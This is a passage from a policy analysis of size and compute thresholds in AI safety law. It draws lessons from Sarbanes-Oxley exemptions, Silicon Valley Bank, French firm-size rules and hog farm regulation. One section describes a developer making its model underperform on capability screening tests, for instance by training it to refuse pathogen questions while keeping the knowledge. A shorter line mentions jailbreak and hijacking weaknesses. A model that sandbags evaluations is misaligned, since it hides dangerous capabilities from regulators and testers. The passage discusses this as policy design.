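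The SEC added a revenue test in 2020. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a company with a public float of up to $700 million is now exempt if its annual revenue is below $100 million. The SEC was thinking of businesses such as biotechnology firms, which can spend years developing a product before selling anything. An AI laboratory with wealthy investors and no customers is in a similar position.

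Companies exempt from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit of internal controls still have more duties than small AI developers do. Their managers must assess those controls, and an outside auditor still examines their financial statements. A small frontier developer in California doesn't have to assess its model's risks. The evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley is therefore about what happens when companies lose an outside check on their self-assessment, and losing the self-assessment too could well be worse.

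### Audit fees saved and weaknesses hidden

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated the costs from exempt companies that had weak controls and didn't disclose them. These companies' operating performance was $719 million lower in total because they left the weaknesses unfixed. Investors learned of the problems late, which delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

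About 9.3% of exempt companies reported effective controls without having them, according to Mondaq's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation*, a summary of the research.

The two costs add up to $1.65 billion, more than four times the savings. That total probably overstates the harm to society, because a delayed fall in share prices mostly moves money between investors. Someone who sold before the bad news came out gained roughly what the buyer lost. But the other cost, $719 million, is by itself nearly twice the savings.

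The savings figure is easier to question. It comes to only about $71,000 for each of the 5,500 companies over eight years ($388 million in total). GAO found that companies that outgrew the exemption between 2019 and 2023 paid a median of $219,000 more in audit fees in the year they lost it, an increase of 13%. If the average exempt company had saved $38,000 a year, the savings would have covered both costs.

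Companies that outgrow an exemption tend to be the largest of those that had it, so the typical exempt company surely saved less than $219,000. Auditors rarely bill separately for the attestation, so nobody knows the average saving well, even though the case against the exemption depends heavily on it.

The costs and savings also fall on different people. Shareholders of every exempt company benefit from lower fees, while only shareholders of the misreporting companies bear the costs that Ge and colleagues measured. Those shareholders at least chose to invest, whereas if a small AI developer hides a dangerous weakness, most of the victims may never have heard of the company.

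*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) is less favourable to the duty itself. It uses the $75 million threshold as a natural experiment. A company with a public float of $70 million is much like one with $80 million, but at first only the larger one had to comply with section 404, so the law is the likely reason for any later difference in their results. Iliev found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress intended, but also imposed real costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small firms.

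These findings are compatible. US companies below the threshold could at first delay complying with all of section 404, so Iliev measured the combined effect of the self-assessment and the attestation. His comparison also relies on the early years, when complying was most expensive. According to an SEC study that GAO cites, the average cost of an attestation fell from about $821,000 to $584,000 after regulators simplified the rules in 2007. Early estimates of what a safety framework or an AI audit costs may be too high for the same reason.

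### Do exempt companies make more mistakes?

Researchers often judge the exemption by counting restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. GAO found that from 2005 to 2011, exempt companies made up 60% of public companies but almost 64% of those that restated. That means they restated about 19% more often than other companies.

In 2009, the data company Audit Analytics found a larger difference. Among companies that claimed to have effective controls, those without an attestation restated 46% more often than those with one. But small companies have fewer accountants, so they might make more mistakes even with an attestation.

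Some exempt companies voluntarily pay for an attestation. An average of 7.5% of them restated their financial statements each year, compared with 8.9% of exempt companies without an attestation. But companies that volunteer probably expect to pass, so this comparison doesn't settle whether attestation reduces restatements either.

Later SEC figures, which GAO reproduces, are harder to interpret. They give the average annual share of companies that made a material restatement, meaning one that corrects an important error, from 2014 to 2016.

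| Type of company | Attestation required? | Material restatements per year |
|---|---|---|
| Public float of $700 million or more | Yes | 1.5% |
| Public float of $75 million to $700 million | Yes | 2.7% |
| Public float below $75 million | No | 2.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% |

Emerging growth companies are recently listed companies with revenue below about $1.2 billion, which a 2012 law exempts for up to five years. They restated their accounts far more often than the other companies, while established companies just above and just below $75 million had almost the same restatement rate. A company's age may therefore matter more than its size. This weakens the case for AI laws that give newcomers lighter duties, since a young laboratory has had little time to build its internal procedures.

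Restatement rates can also mislead because a company restates only after someone finds the error. Suppose 10% of exempt companies have a serious error and a quarter of those errors are found. Their restatement rate is 2.5%. If 5.4% of audited companies have a serious error and half are found, their rate is 2.7%. The audited companies look slightly worse, although they are about half as likely to have a serious error. SEC officials told GAO that the chance of detection could differ between exempt and nonexempt companies. Counts of AI incidents also depend on how many are detected.

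Attestations also miss many problems. A 2023 study that GAO cites looked at companies that later restated their accounts. Only 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Auditors had approved the controls at the rest. AI auditors may miss more, because they don't yet have a detailed standard like the one financial auditors had followed since 2007.

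### Does self-assessment work without a check?

Some evidence suggests that self-assessment helps even if nobody verifies it. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* studied companies with market values below $150 million. After the smallest ones had to start assessing their own controls, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell more than that of slightly larger companies, whose auditors already had to attest to their controls.

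Evidence from Canada is less encouraging. Managers of every public company there must assess and report on their controls, but auditors don't have to. Researchers writing in CFO, a publication for finance executives, used restatements to identify Canadian-listed companies that probably had weak controls. They concluded that managers can't be relied on to report such weaknesses unless someone outside the company pushes them to.

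Both results could be right, because a manager who has to review the company's controls may quietly fix some errors but not disclose weaknesses that would be expensive to fix. If AI developers behave similarly, requiring them to assess their own models would make the models safer, but regulators would learn little. Small developers in California don't have to assess their models, so the state may get neither the added safety nor the information.

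*SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, found that the evidence on whether the act did more good than harm was inconclusive. The quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved since the act, but there was only weak evidence that the act was the cause. The researchers had a decade of data on thousands of companies, far more than anyone will soon have on frontier AI developers.

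### How the exemption grew

In 2011 the SEC's staff considered whether to ease the attestation requirement for companies with public floats between $75 million and $250 million. They found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal (2011).

Fifteen years later, in May 2026, the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion would need an attestation, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, an analysis of the public comments. A company would have to exceed that threshold for two consecutive years before it lost the exemption, and a newly listed company would be exempt for at least five years, however large it was. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, but that these companies account for only about 6.5% of the total public float.

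The SEC argues partly that its proposal would simplify the rules. Companies currently fall into several overlapping categories with different duties. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) quotes Commissioner Hester Peirce as saying that companies and their lawyers need "flow charts, cheat sheets, and lots of caffeine" to work out their status. An AI developer that has to compare three state laws with a federal one might have similar trouble working out its duties.

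Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, agrees that the categories need simplifying but opposes the proposal in its current form. He argues that Congress meant the relief for emerging growth companies to be temporary, and that the SEC's proposal would make lighter duties the permanent default for most companies. Other commenters disagreed about the $2 billion threshold and the wider exemption, and the SEC had not issued a final rule when Mondaq summarised the comments.

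The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) also proposes to redefine which companies count as small entities under the Regulatory Flexibility Act. That would change which companies get special consideration when the SEC writes later rules.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The banking case shows what can happen when a company in a lighter tier grows faster than its supervisors expect. It involves only one company, so it isn't enough to estimate the average effect of a threshold.

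After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised that threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed in March 2023.

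Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in capital and $100 billion in bonds with an average duration of five years, which means that each percentage-point rise in rates cuts the bonds' value by about 5%, or $5 billion. A two-point rise wipes out the bank's capital on paper. The bank can survive if it holds the bonds until they are repaid in full, but if depositors want their money back sooner, it has to sell the bonds at a loss. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank two days after it announced a loss on bond sales.

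The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review seven weeks later that gave four reasons for the failure. The first was that the bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. The second was that supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. The third was that when supervisors did find problems, they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

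The remaining reason was that, after the 2018 law, the Fed set tiers of rules based on banks' size and risk, which it calls tailoring, and changed its supervisory policy. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, these changes lowered standards, made the rules more complex and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive.

Defenders of the 2018 law reply that the older rules wouldn't have revealed the bank's interest-rate risk. The Fed's main stress test in 2022, for example, assumed a severe recession with very low interest rates. Bonds gain value when rates fall, so the hypothetical bank above would have gained about $5 billion for each percentage-point drop. A bank could have passed this test and still been ruined when rates rose.

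The Fed partly accepted this point in its review. Stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to a passage of the review quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The older rules would have required more capital and more liquid assets, meaning cash and investments that a bank can sell quickly. Those might have given the bank more time, though it isn't clear they would have been enough.

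The Fed's inspector general later investigated too. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), read the inspector general's findings as more critical of the supervisory staff, and as blaming tailoring for less intense supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) made the related argument that examiners already had considerable powers and should have used them on the core risks to the bank's finances.

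The higher threshold probably contributed to the failure but wasn't the main cause. Supervisors knew about some of the bank's weaknesses but didn't get them fixed in time. A law that requires AI developers to test their models could fail in the same way if nobody makes them act on the results.

### How to detect firms that stay small

Economists can often tell that firms are avoiding a rule by looking at how many firms there are of each size. The number usually falls smoothly as size increases. If a rule starts to apply at 50 employees and firms avoid it, there will be more firms with 49 employees than expected and fewer with 50, a pattern economists call bunching.

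To estimate how many firms stay below a size threshold to avoid heavier duties, a researcher fits a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes well away from the threshold, then uses it to predict the number near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 employees and the curve predicts 1,000 firms with 45 to 49 employees and 800 with 50 to 54, but the data show 1,300 and 500. About 300 firms seem to have stayed below the threshold, or 38% of those expected just above it.

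The researcher then has to rule out other explanations. If a similar jump appears at 40 or 60 employees, where no rule begins, the threshold may not be the cause. If the jump existed before the rule did, the rule can't have caused it. Some firms may also avoid the rule without staying small by misreporting their size, for example by leaving part-time staff out of the count.

### French firms with 49 employees

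Many French labour laws, including the requirement to set up a works council to represent staff, apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these laws using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

Garicano and colleagues inferred the cost of the rules from how far firms would go to avoid them. Suppose a firm would have 56 employees if there were no threshold, but stops at 49. If each of the seven extra workers would have added €3,000 a year in profit, the firm gives up €21,000 a year. It would do this only if it expected the rules to cost at least that much. Applying this reasoning to the whole distribution of firms, they estimated that the rules cost employers the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

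The estimated total loss to the economy from the 2.3% tax is 3.4% of GDP. Much of that loss depends on how wages respond. If wages can fall, workers bear some of the cost through lower pay and firms keep hiring; otherwise, firms hire fewer people. With fully flexible wages, the estimated loss drops to 1.3% of GDP.

In an earlier version of the study, using data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated a wider range of losses, from less than 1% of GDP with flexible wages to more than 5% with rigid ones. The evidence that the laws affected firms' size is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of the damage. In both wage scenarios, workers lost the most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained the most.

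### Hog farms below 2,500 animals

A size threshold can make sense when a few large firms produce most of an industry's output. Sneeringer and Key (2010), in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, point out that it can then cover most production while regulators deal with relatively few firms. One example is American livestock farming, where the risk is water pollution from manure.

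New federal rules in 2003 put stricter duties on the largest farms, with a threshold of 2,500 animals for hogs. Before the rules, the number of farms changed smoothly with size around that threshold. By 2007, the number dropped sharply between farms just below the threshold and those just above it. An estimated 8% of nearby farms that might otherwise have come under the rules had avoided them by staying just below the threshold, and the figure was as high as 23% in some states.

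Most existing hog farms didn't shrink to get below the regulatory threshold. Sneeringer and Key (2011) report in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* that avoidance came mainly from new farms that opened just below it. This makes sense, because a farmer who has already paid for a barn for 3,000 hogs loses money by leaving part of it empty, while one who hasn't built yet can easily plan for 2,400.

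The rules still did some good. Chen, Lade and colleagues (2024), in *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality*, compared records of hog farms in Iowa with measurements of water quality and found that ammonia levels downstream of large farms fell by 6% to 9%. This modest improvement suggests that a threshold can be worth having even if some firms avoid it. The overall benefit would be smaller if new farms below the threshold were polluting other streams.

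### What carries over to AI

The finding about unverified reports probably applies best to AI. The managers of some exempt companies claimed to have sound controls when they didn't, and an AI developer can have similar reasons to overstate its safety, regardless of how many firms there are or how fast they grow.

The French result carries over less well, because leading AI companies grow so quickly that staying small would be very expensive. Suppose a laboratory has $490 million in revenue and expects to triple it next year. To stay below California's $500 million threshold, it would have to turn away almost $1 billion in sales. Even at one cent of profit per dollar, it would give up nearly $10 million, almost five times the $2 million compliance cost assumed earlier.

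The hog farms are a better guide to how new developers might behave. An established laboratory won't shrink to avoid a safety framework, but the founders of a new one can consider the threshold when deciding how to raise money, whose model to build on and what to sell.

Even if developers bunched below a threshold, the methods that worked in France couldn't detect it. Those methods need data on hundreds or thousands of firms, and probably only five developers have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If one of them reported $480 million in revenue two years in a row, a statistician couldn't tell whether it was avoiding the law or couldn't find more customers.

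Bunching below a compute threshold would be even harder to spot, because outsiders' estimates are too rough to distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. An investigator would need the developer's internal records.

Fast growth also makes slow transitions between tiers more dangerous, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. Suppose an AI law copied the SEC's proposal and required a company to exceed the threshold for two consecutive years. A laboratory whose revenue was $600 million in 2027 and tripled every year would reach $1.8 billion in 2028 and move to the upper tier in 2029, when its revenue would be $5.4 billion. The same delay would hardly matter for a manufacturer that grows by 3% a year.

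The largest difference between these cases and AI is how closely the harm depends on the firm's size. The 81% of companies that the SEC wants to exempt account for only 6.5% of the total public float, which limits how much their investors can lose. A small hog farm produces less manure than a large one. The harm from an AI catastrophe may not depend on the developer's size. Banking is the closest of the four cases to AI in this respect, because a bank outside the strictest tier caused problems that spread to other banks.

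### How an AI developer could stay below a threshold

An AI developer can try to stay in a lower tier without giving up much business, for example by splitting into one company that trains the model and another that sells it. The affiliate rules in California's law and the FRONTIER Act largely prevent this because the two companies have the same owner.

Affiliate rules generally depend on control, so they don't cover independent partners. A laboratory could license its model to an independent distributor that sells $900 million worth of access and pays the laboratory $300 million. The laboratory would then be below California's revenue threshold. The distributor could even own 30% of the laboratory, as long as that stake didn't give it control.

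Another way is to **license a base model** instead of training one from scratch. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and licenses the weights to an unrelated company, which trains it further with the same amount. The finished model took 1.8 × 10^26 operations in total. The second company is a frontier developer if the law counts the original training; otherwise, neither company is. California's wording is ambiguous on this point, and its affiliate rule doesn't resolve this because it adds up revenue, not operations.

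A company can also **delay revenue**. Suppose it has earned $495 million by mid-December and is about to sign a $20 million contract that would all count as revenue at once. If it waits until January to sign, it stays in California's lower tier for another year. This would be less useful under the FRONTIER Act, which adds up revenue over 36 months and recalculates the total every month, so delaying a contract by a month would usually gain the company only a month.

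A drug company that wants early access to a model might buy $50 million of the laboratory's shares instead of paying for a subscription. If the shares were worth less than that, the laboratory's accountants might insist on counting part of the money as revenue. If the price was fair, they would have little reason to do so, and an affiliate rule wouldn't apply to such a small stake.

The easiest way to stay below a revenue threshold is to have a business plan that doesn't need revenue for several years, like developer C's in the earlier comparison. An affiliate rule wouldn't put such a developer over the threshold if its affiliates have no revenue either.

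## How can thresholds be set and moved so that risky models are not missed?

No single threshold catches every risky model, because developers can fall below different thresholds for unrelated reasons. Developer C from the earlier comparison has spent $12 billion on AI in three years but has no revenue, so the FRONTIER Act's revenue tests keep it in the base tier. Another company might train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the bill would not cover it at all.

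That company, here called developer E, trained its only model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $110 million at the chip prices used earlier. Over the past 36 months it earned $30 million and spent $400 million on AI. Its model can give a novice useful help with a pathogen, but nobody has tested for this.

The table shows what would happen to C and E if Congress made one change to the FRONTIER Act and left the rest alone.

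| Change | Developer C | Developer E |
|---|---|---|
| None | Base tier | Exempt |
| Revenue or spending, instead of both | Very large tier | Exempt |
| Research spending alone, with no compute test | Upper-tier duties | Exempt, unless the threshold is very low |
| High benchmark scores also make a model a frontier model | Base tier | Base tier, if someone runs the tests |
| Officials can lower the compute threshold | Base tier | Base tier |
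| Officials can designate single models | Upper-tier duties, if they learn of the model | Upper-tier duties, if they learn of the danger |
| A report can trigger an evaluation | Evaluation after a reported incident | Exempt |
| A public body tests models | Tests, if it has a right of access | Tests, if it picks this model |
| Longer grace period | Base tier | Exempt |

### Revenue or spending

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act but calls it a loophole that developers must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to be placed in the very large tier. A venture still doing research could spend far more than $10 billion before it earns anything. King would place a developer in that tier for passing either test.

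That would catch C, but King proposes the change only for the very large tier. The bill requires "large" developers to write a framework, and that definition has its own revenue test. C would count as a very large developer but not a large one, so it would have to pay for an outside assessment of a framework it isn't required to write. Congress would need to change both definitions.

Changing "and" to "or" in both tiers would also pull in some odd cases. The retailer that earns $30 billion a year and has trained one frontier model for $200 million would move from the base tier to the very large tier because of its retail revenue. A start-up that earns $20 million a year would become large as soon as it trained a frontier model, since its three-year revenue of $60 million exceeds the $50 million threshold. Counting only revenue from AI, as Anthropic's proposal does, would exclude the retailer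 but not the start-up.

Dropping the revenue tests and keeping the spending tests would be simpler. C would then count as very large, while the retailer and the start-up would stay in the base tier. No developer would lose any duties, because removing one of two conditions can only add companies to a tier. Start-ups that have raised money but sold little would lose their relief, though one that spends $1 billion can afford a framework.

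California would need a different amendment, one that keeps the compute test and adds spending as an alternative to revenue. Its law covers only developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, which the Assembly committee added in July 2025 to protect start-ups. Requiring only one of the two tests would cover every company with more than $500 million in revenue, including those that have never trained a model.

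### Regulating the firm by its research spending

A law could also drop the compute test and base coverage only on the firm. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed thresholds based on a firm's research spending. A company's duties could then apply to all its general-purpose models, however much compute each one took to train. This would cover leading models like GPT-5, which may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train even though OpenAI spends billions.

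C would owe the full duties under any plausible spending threshold, but E would not, because it spends only about $133 million a year. This fits Bommasani and colleagues' warning, quoted in a law-firm post in the Open Legal Blog Archive, that thresholds based on a developer's properties "may inadvertently ignore key players". A threshold low enough to cover E would also cover many banks, drug companies and car makers with large AI departments. Limiting the law to companies that train general-purpose models would exclude most of those companies, but officials would still have to decide what counts as research. For example, if an investor lends a laboratory chips in return for shares, the laboratory could do a lot of research while spending little cash.

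Headcount would be a worse measure than spending. A proposed ballot measure filed with the California Attorney General would cover a company only if it had its main frontier research site in California or at least 100 people there working mainly on frontier AI. A company with its main research site in London could avoid the measure by keeping 99 such people in California and hiring any others in Nevada.

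### Capability tests as a trigger

King would also count a model as a frontier model if it scored high enough on any one of several demanding benchmarks. The Commerce Department would choose and update the benchmarks. Bommasani and colleagues would combine benchmark scores with other factors, such as the number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

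A capability trigger suits E better than any size test because it targets the danger itself. But King's version changes only the definition of a frontier model. E would enter the base tier and owe a short transparency report and incident reports, and nobody would have to examine its safeguards. To require more of E, the rule would have to impose upper-tier duties on any developer whose model scores high on a dangerous capability, regardless of size.

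Somebody also has to run the benchmarks, and E has no duty to do so. A capability trigger therefore needs a lower compute threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, above which every model gets a short screening test. Suppose 100 models pass that threshold and five are dangerous. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, it flags about 14 models and misses one dangerous one. If screening costs $50,000 per model and the full duties cost $2 million per flagged model, the total is about $32 million, compared with $200 million for applying the full duties to all 100 models.

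A developer that wants to stay out of the upper tier has a reason to make its model do badly on the test. It could, for instance, train the model to refuse questions about pathogens, which would hide the knowledge without removing it. Testers would need a version of the model without these refusals, as well as questions the developer had never seen. Test results also arrive only after training, though testing partly trained versions would give the developer some warning.

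### The FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. A new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to obligations that arise later.

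The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best separates developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from those whose activities do not. One factor to consider is progress in algorithmic efficiency, which is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. But if the Under Secretary concluded that dangerous models now needed only 5 × 10^25 operations, they would have no power to lower the threshold to that level, despite the instruction to match it to the risk.

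King objects that a leading developer might reach the same capabilities with less compute, and that nobody can safely assume training runs will keep growing. He thinks Congress should at least allow the threshold to be lowered as well as raised. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar criticism of California's fixed threshold, although it generally approves of the law's narrow scope. It says algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that first needs 10^26 operations would need only 8 × 10^25, E's amount, about five months later. The rates estimated earlier from Epoch's data are even faster.

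There is a reasonable case for the upward-only rule. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies can cross a fixed threshold each year, so the law covers more developers unless officials raise the threshold. An official who could lower it might extend the law to many small companies without a vote in Congress, and under this bill even base-tier developers face large fines. Investors may also be more willing to fund a laboratory if they know that its planned model will stay exempt.

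An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. The California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opposition, so companies evidently care about it.

But the bill's other rules already provide most of the predictability. With 20,000 chips, E's training run would take about 116 days, so a run already under way could finish before a lower threshold took effect. Congress could also limit how far coverage spreads, for example by forbidding any threshold below 10^25, allowing the Under Secretary to cut the figure by no more than half in one review, and requiring written evidence that models below the old threshold were dangerous. By Epoch's count in May, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered about 18 models instead of three.

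The upward-only rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the compute threshold to 10^27 operations and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 then turns out to be dangerous. An agency can normally repeal its own regulations, but the developer could argue that the bill authorises only increases. The preemption clause would still stop states from imposing their own duties on that developer.

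On balance, officials should be able to lower the threshold within limits, but this would improve safety less than King suggests. If the threshold fell to 5 × 10^25, E would join the base tier and still would not have to test its model. Officials would learn that the model exists, and they could issue an emergency order if they found out about the danger some other way.

Some dangerous models fall below the threshold because their developers trained them on the outputs of stronger models. New York briefly had a rule aimed at such models. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) describes the version that the governor signed in December 2025, before the March 2026 amendment. That version also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. E's $110 million run would have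 qualified if E had trained on a frontier model's outputs. Such a rule is hard to enforce because outsiders often can't tell where a developer got its training data.

### Designating a single model

A US official could have a power like the European Commission's to move an individual model to the upper tier even if its training compute is below the threshold. If a customer noticed that E's model gave unusually good advice about pathogens, the official could impose the upper-tier duties on E without changing the threshold for anyone else. The official could also use this power on C's internal model if an employee reported it.

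Letting an official designate models is less predictable for developers than a numerical threshold. The official might also designate an unpopular company's model but not a well-connected company's. Written criteria, a right to appeal and an expiry date after a year or so would reduce these risks. Even so, companies that opposed letting California's Attorney General adjust a general definition would probably oppose letting an official single out their models.

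The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are not a good substitute for designation. The commerce secretary can issue one only if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and by then it may be too late for an evaluation to help. Designation could be based on a weaker suspicion because it would lead first to a test instead of a shutdown.

### A report that triggers an evaluation

Congress could let the Under Secretary order an evaluation when a developer's report raises concerns, for example because the developer has lost control of a model or admits that it never tested for dangerous capabilities. The bill already allows an extra assessment after an incident at a very large developer. Extending this to the base tier would cost nothing in most years and would reach C after a reported incident, but not E, which has no duty to report.

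Developers might report less if reporting an incident triggered an evaluation. Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million, and a developer has had an incident that it could plausibly describe as minor. If hiding it for ten days could bring a $10 million fine but the chance of discovery is only 5%, the expected fine is $500,000, so a developer that cared only about money would keep quiet. If the government paid for the evaluation, reporting would be cheaper, unless the evaluation also delayed a release.

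California may expand incident reporting. In November 2026, the state published recommendations made with advice from experts convened by Governor Newsom. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Better protection for contractors would help officials hear about untested models, because outside testers often see problems first.

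### Public testing for small developers

If the government tests small developers' models or pays someone else to do so, the cost of compliance is no longer a good reason to leave those models untested. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, though he would leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. The June draft of the federal bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029. If a thorough evaluation cost $1 million, testing all 18 models that Epoch counted above 10^25 operations would cost less than a fifth of one year's funding.

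Paying for tests is easier than getting access to the models. CAISI has no regulatory authority, so C could refuse to let it examine an internal model. Officials could buy access to E's model but would have little reason to choose it over hundreds of others. A law would have to require developers above some lower compute threshold to notify the agency before release and give it a version of the model to test. The agency would also need enough staff. If one team needed three weeks for each model, two teams could test about 34 models a year, and a small laboratory could lose a month of sales while waiting.

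California's November recommendations include ways to make private auditors more independent. CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, which now choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. A small developer puts less of this pressure on auditors than a large one because it has little money to spend on future contracts, but assignment would still stop it from choosing a lenient auditor.

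The recommendations would also add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. The legislature could fund small developers' evaluations the same way. If five large developers each paid auditors $10 million a year, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million, enough for five evaluations at $1 million each.

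A spending test combined with public screening above 10^25 operations would cover both C and E. C would need a framework and outside assessment because it spends $4 billion a year. E would take a publicly funded screening test and face further duties only if its model did well on dangerous tasks. The combination would still miss a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, so designation would be useful as a backup.

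### Grace periods

A grace period can make a lower threshold easier to accept, though it doesn't bring more models under a law. Brookings notes that observers worry California's thresholds create a regulatory cliff, where a company suddenly takes on many duties. The FRONTIER Act reduces that problem by giving companies 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

Ninety days is reasonable for writing documents, but C would spend about another $1 billion on AI in that time. If a revised bill put C in an upper tier, it could train and use a new model internally before its framework was due. A delay would be even worse if it let E release its model before testing it. Legislators could instead phase in the duties, with tests for dangerous capabilities due before the next release, a framework due after 90 days, and the first audit after a year, when the auditor would have some months of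 compliance to examine.

### California's review of its definitions

No California official can change the state's thresholds, but the California Department of Technology must review them every year. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, according to its web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. As of August 2026, the State of California's list of reports owed to the legislature showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

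Under the statute's text at Counsel Stack, the department must weigh whether a definition lets developers find out early if the law covers them, whether it is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. These factors favour a spending test, because a company plans its budget in advance and its accountants can confirm the total. They count against capability tests, even though capability is a better guide to danger.

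The department must also aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which isn't the same as covering dangerous models. Suppose it recommended a threshold of one-tenth of the largest known training run. In July 2025, when the largest was Grok 4's, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 and would have covered E's model. If the largest run had then grown 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's middle scenario, the threshold would have passed 8 × 10^25 within four months, exempting E's model even though it was no safer.

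Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites DeepSeek's models as examples of risk below California's threshold. CAISI found them far more vulnerable than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent, and to jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards. Weak safeguards don't depend on training compute, so no compute threshold would reliably pick out these models. Carnegie describes the law's yearly review as an acknowledgement that risky models may fall below the threshold.

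A year later, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and others listed which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Its summary does not recommend a threshold, but it does say that SB 53 aims to generate evidence for future policy. That aim is an argument for wide coverage with light duties, since officials already know far more about OpenAI than about developers like C and E.

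The November recommendations are separate from the yearly review and could change coverage much more. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, says the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Taken literally, that would cover both C and E and end small developers' exemption from evaluation. But *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying an Anadolu news agency report, says the standards would apply to major developers of advanced models. If "major" meant more than $500 million in revenue, C and E would still not be covered.

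The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and members could introduce bills starting December 7, 2026. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would probably take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations at the start of 2027 will need only about 3 × 10^25 when the law takes effect.
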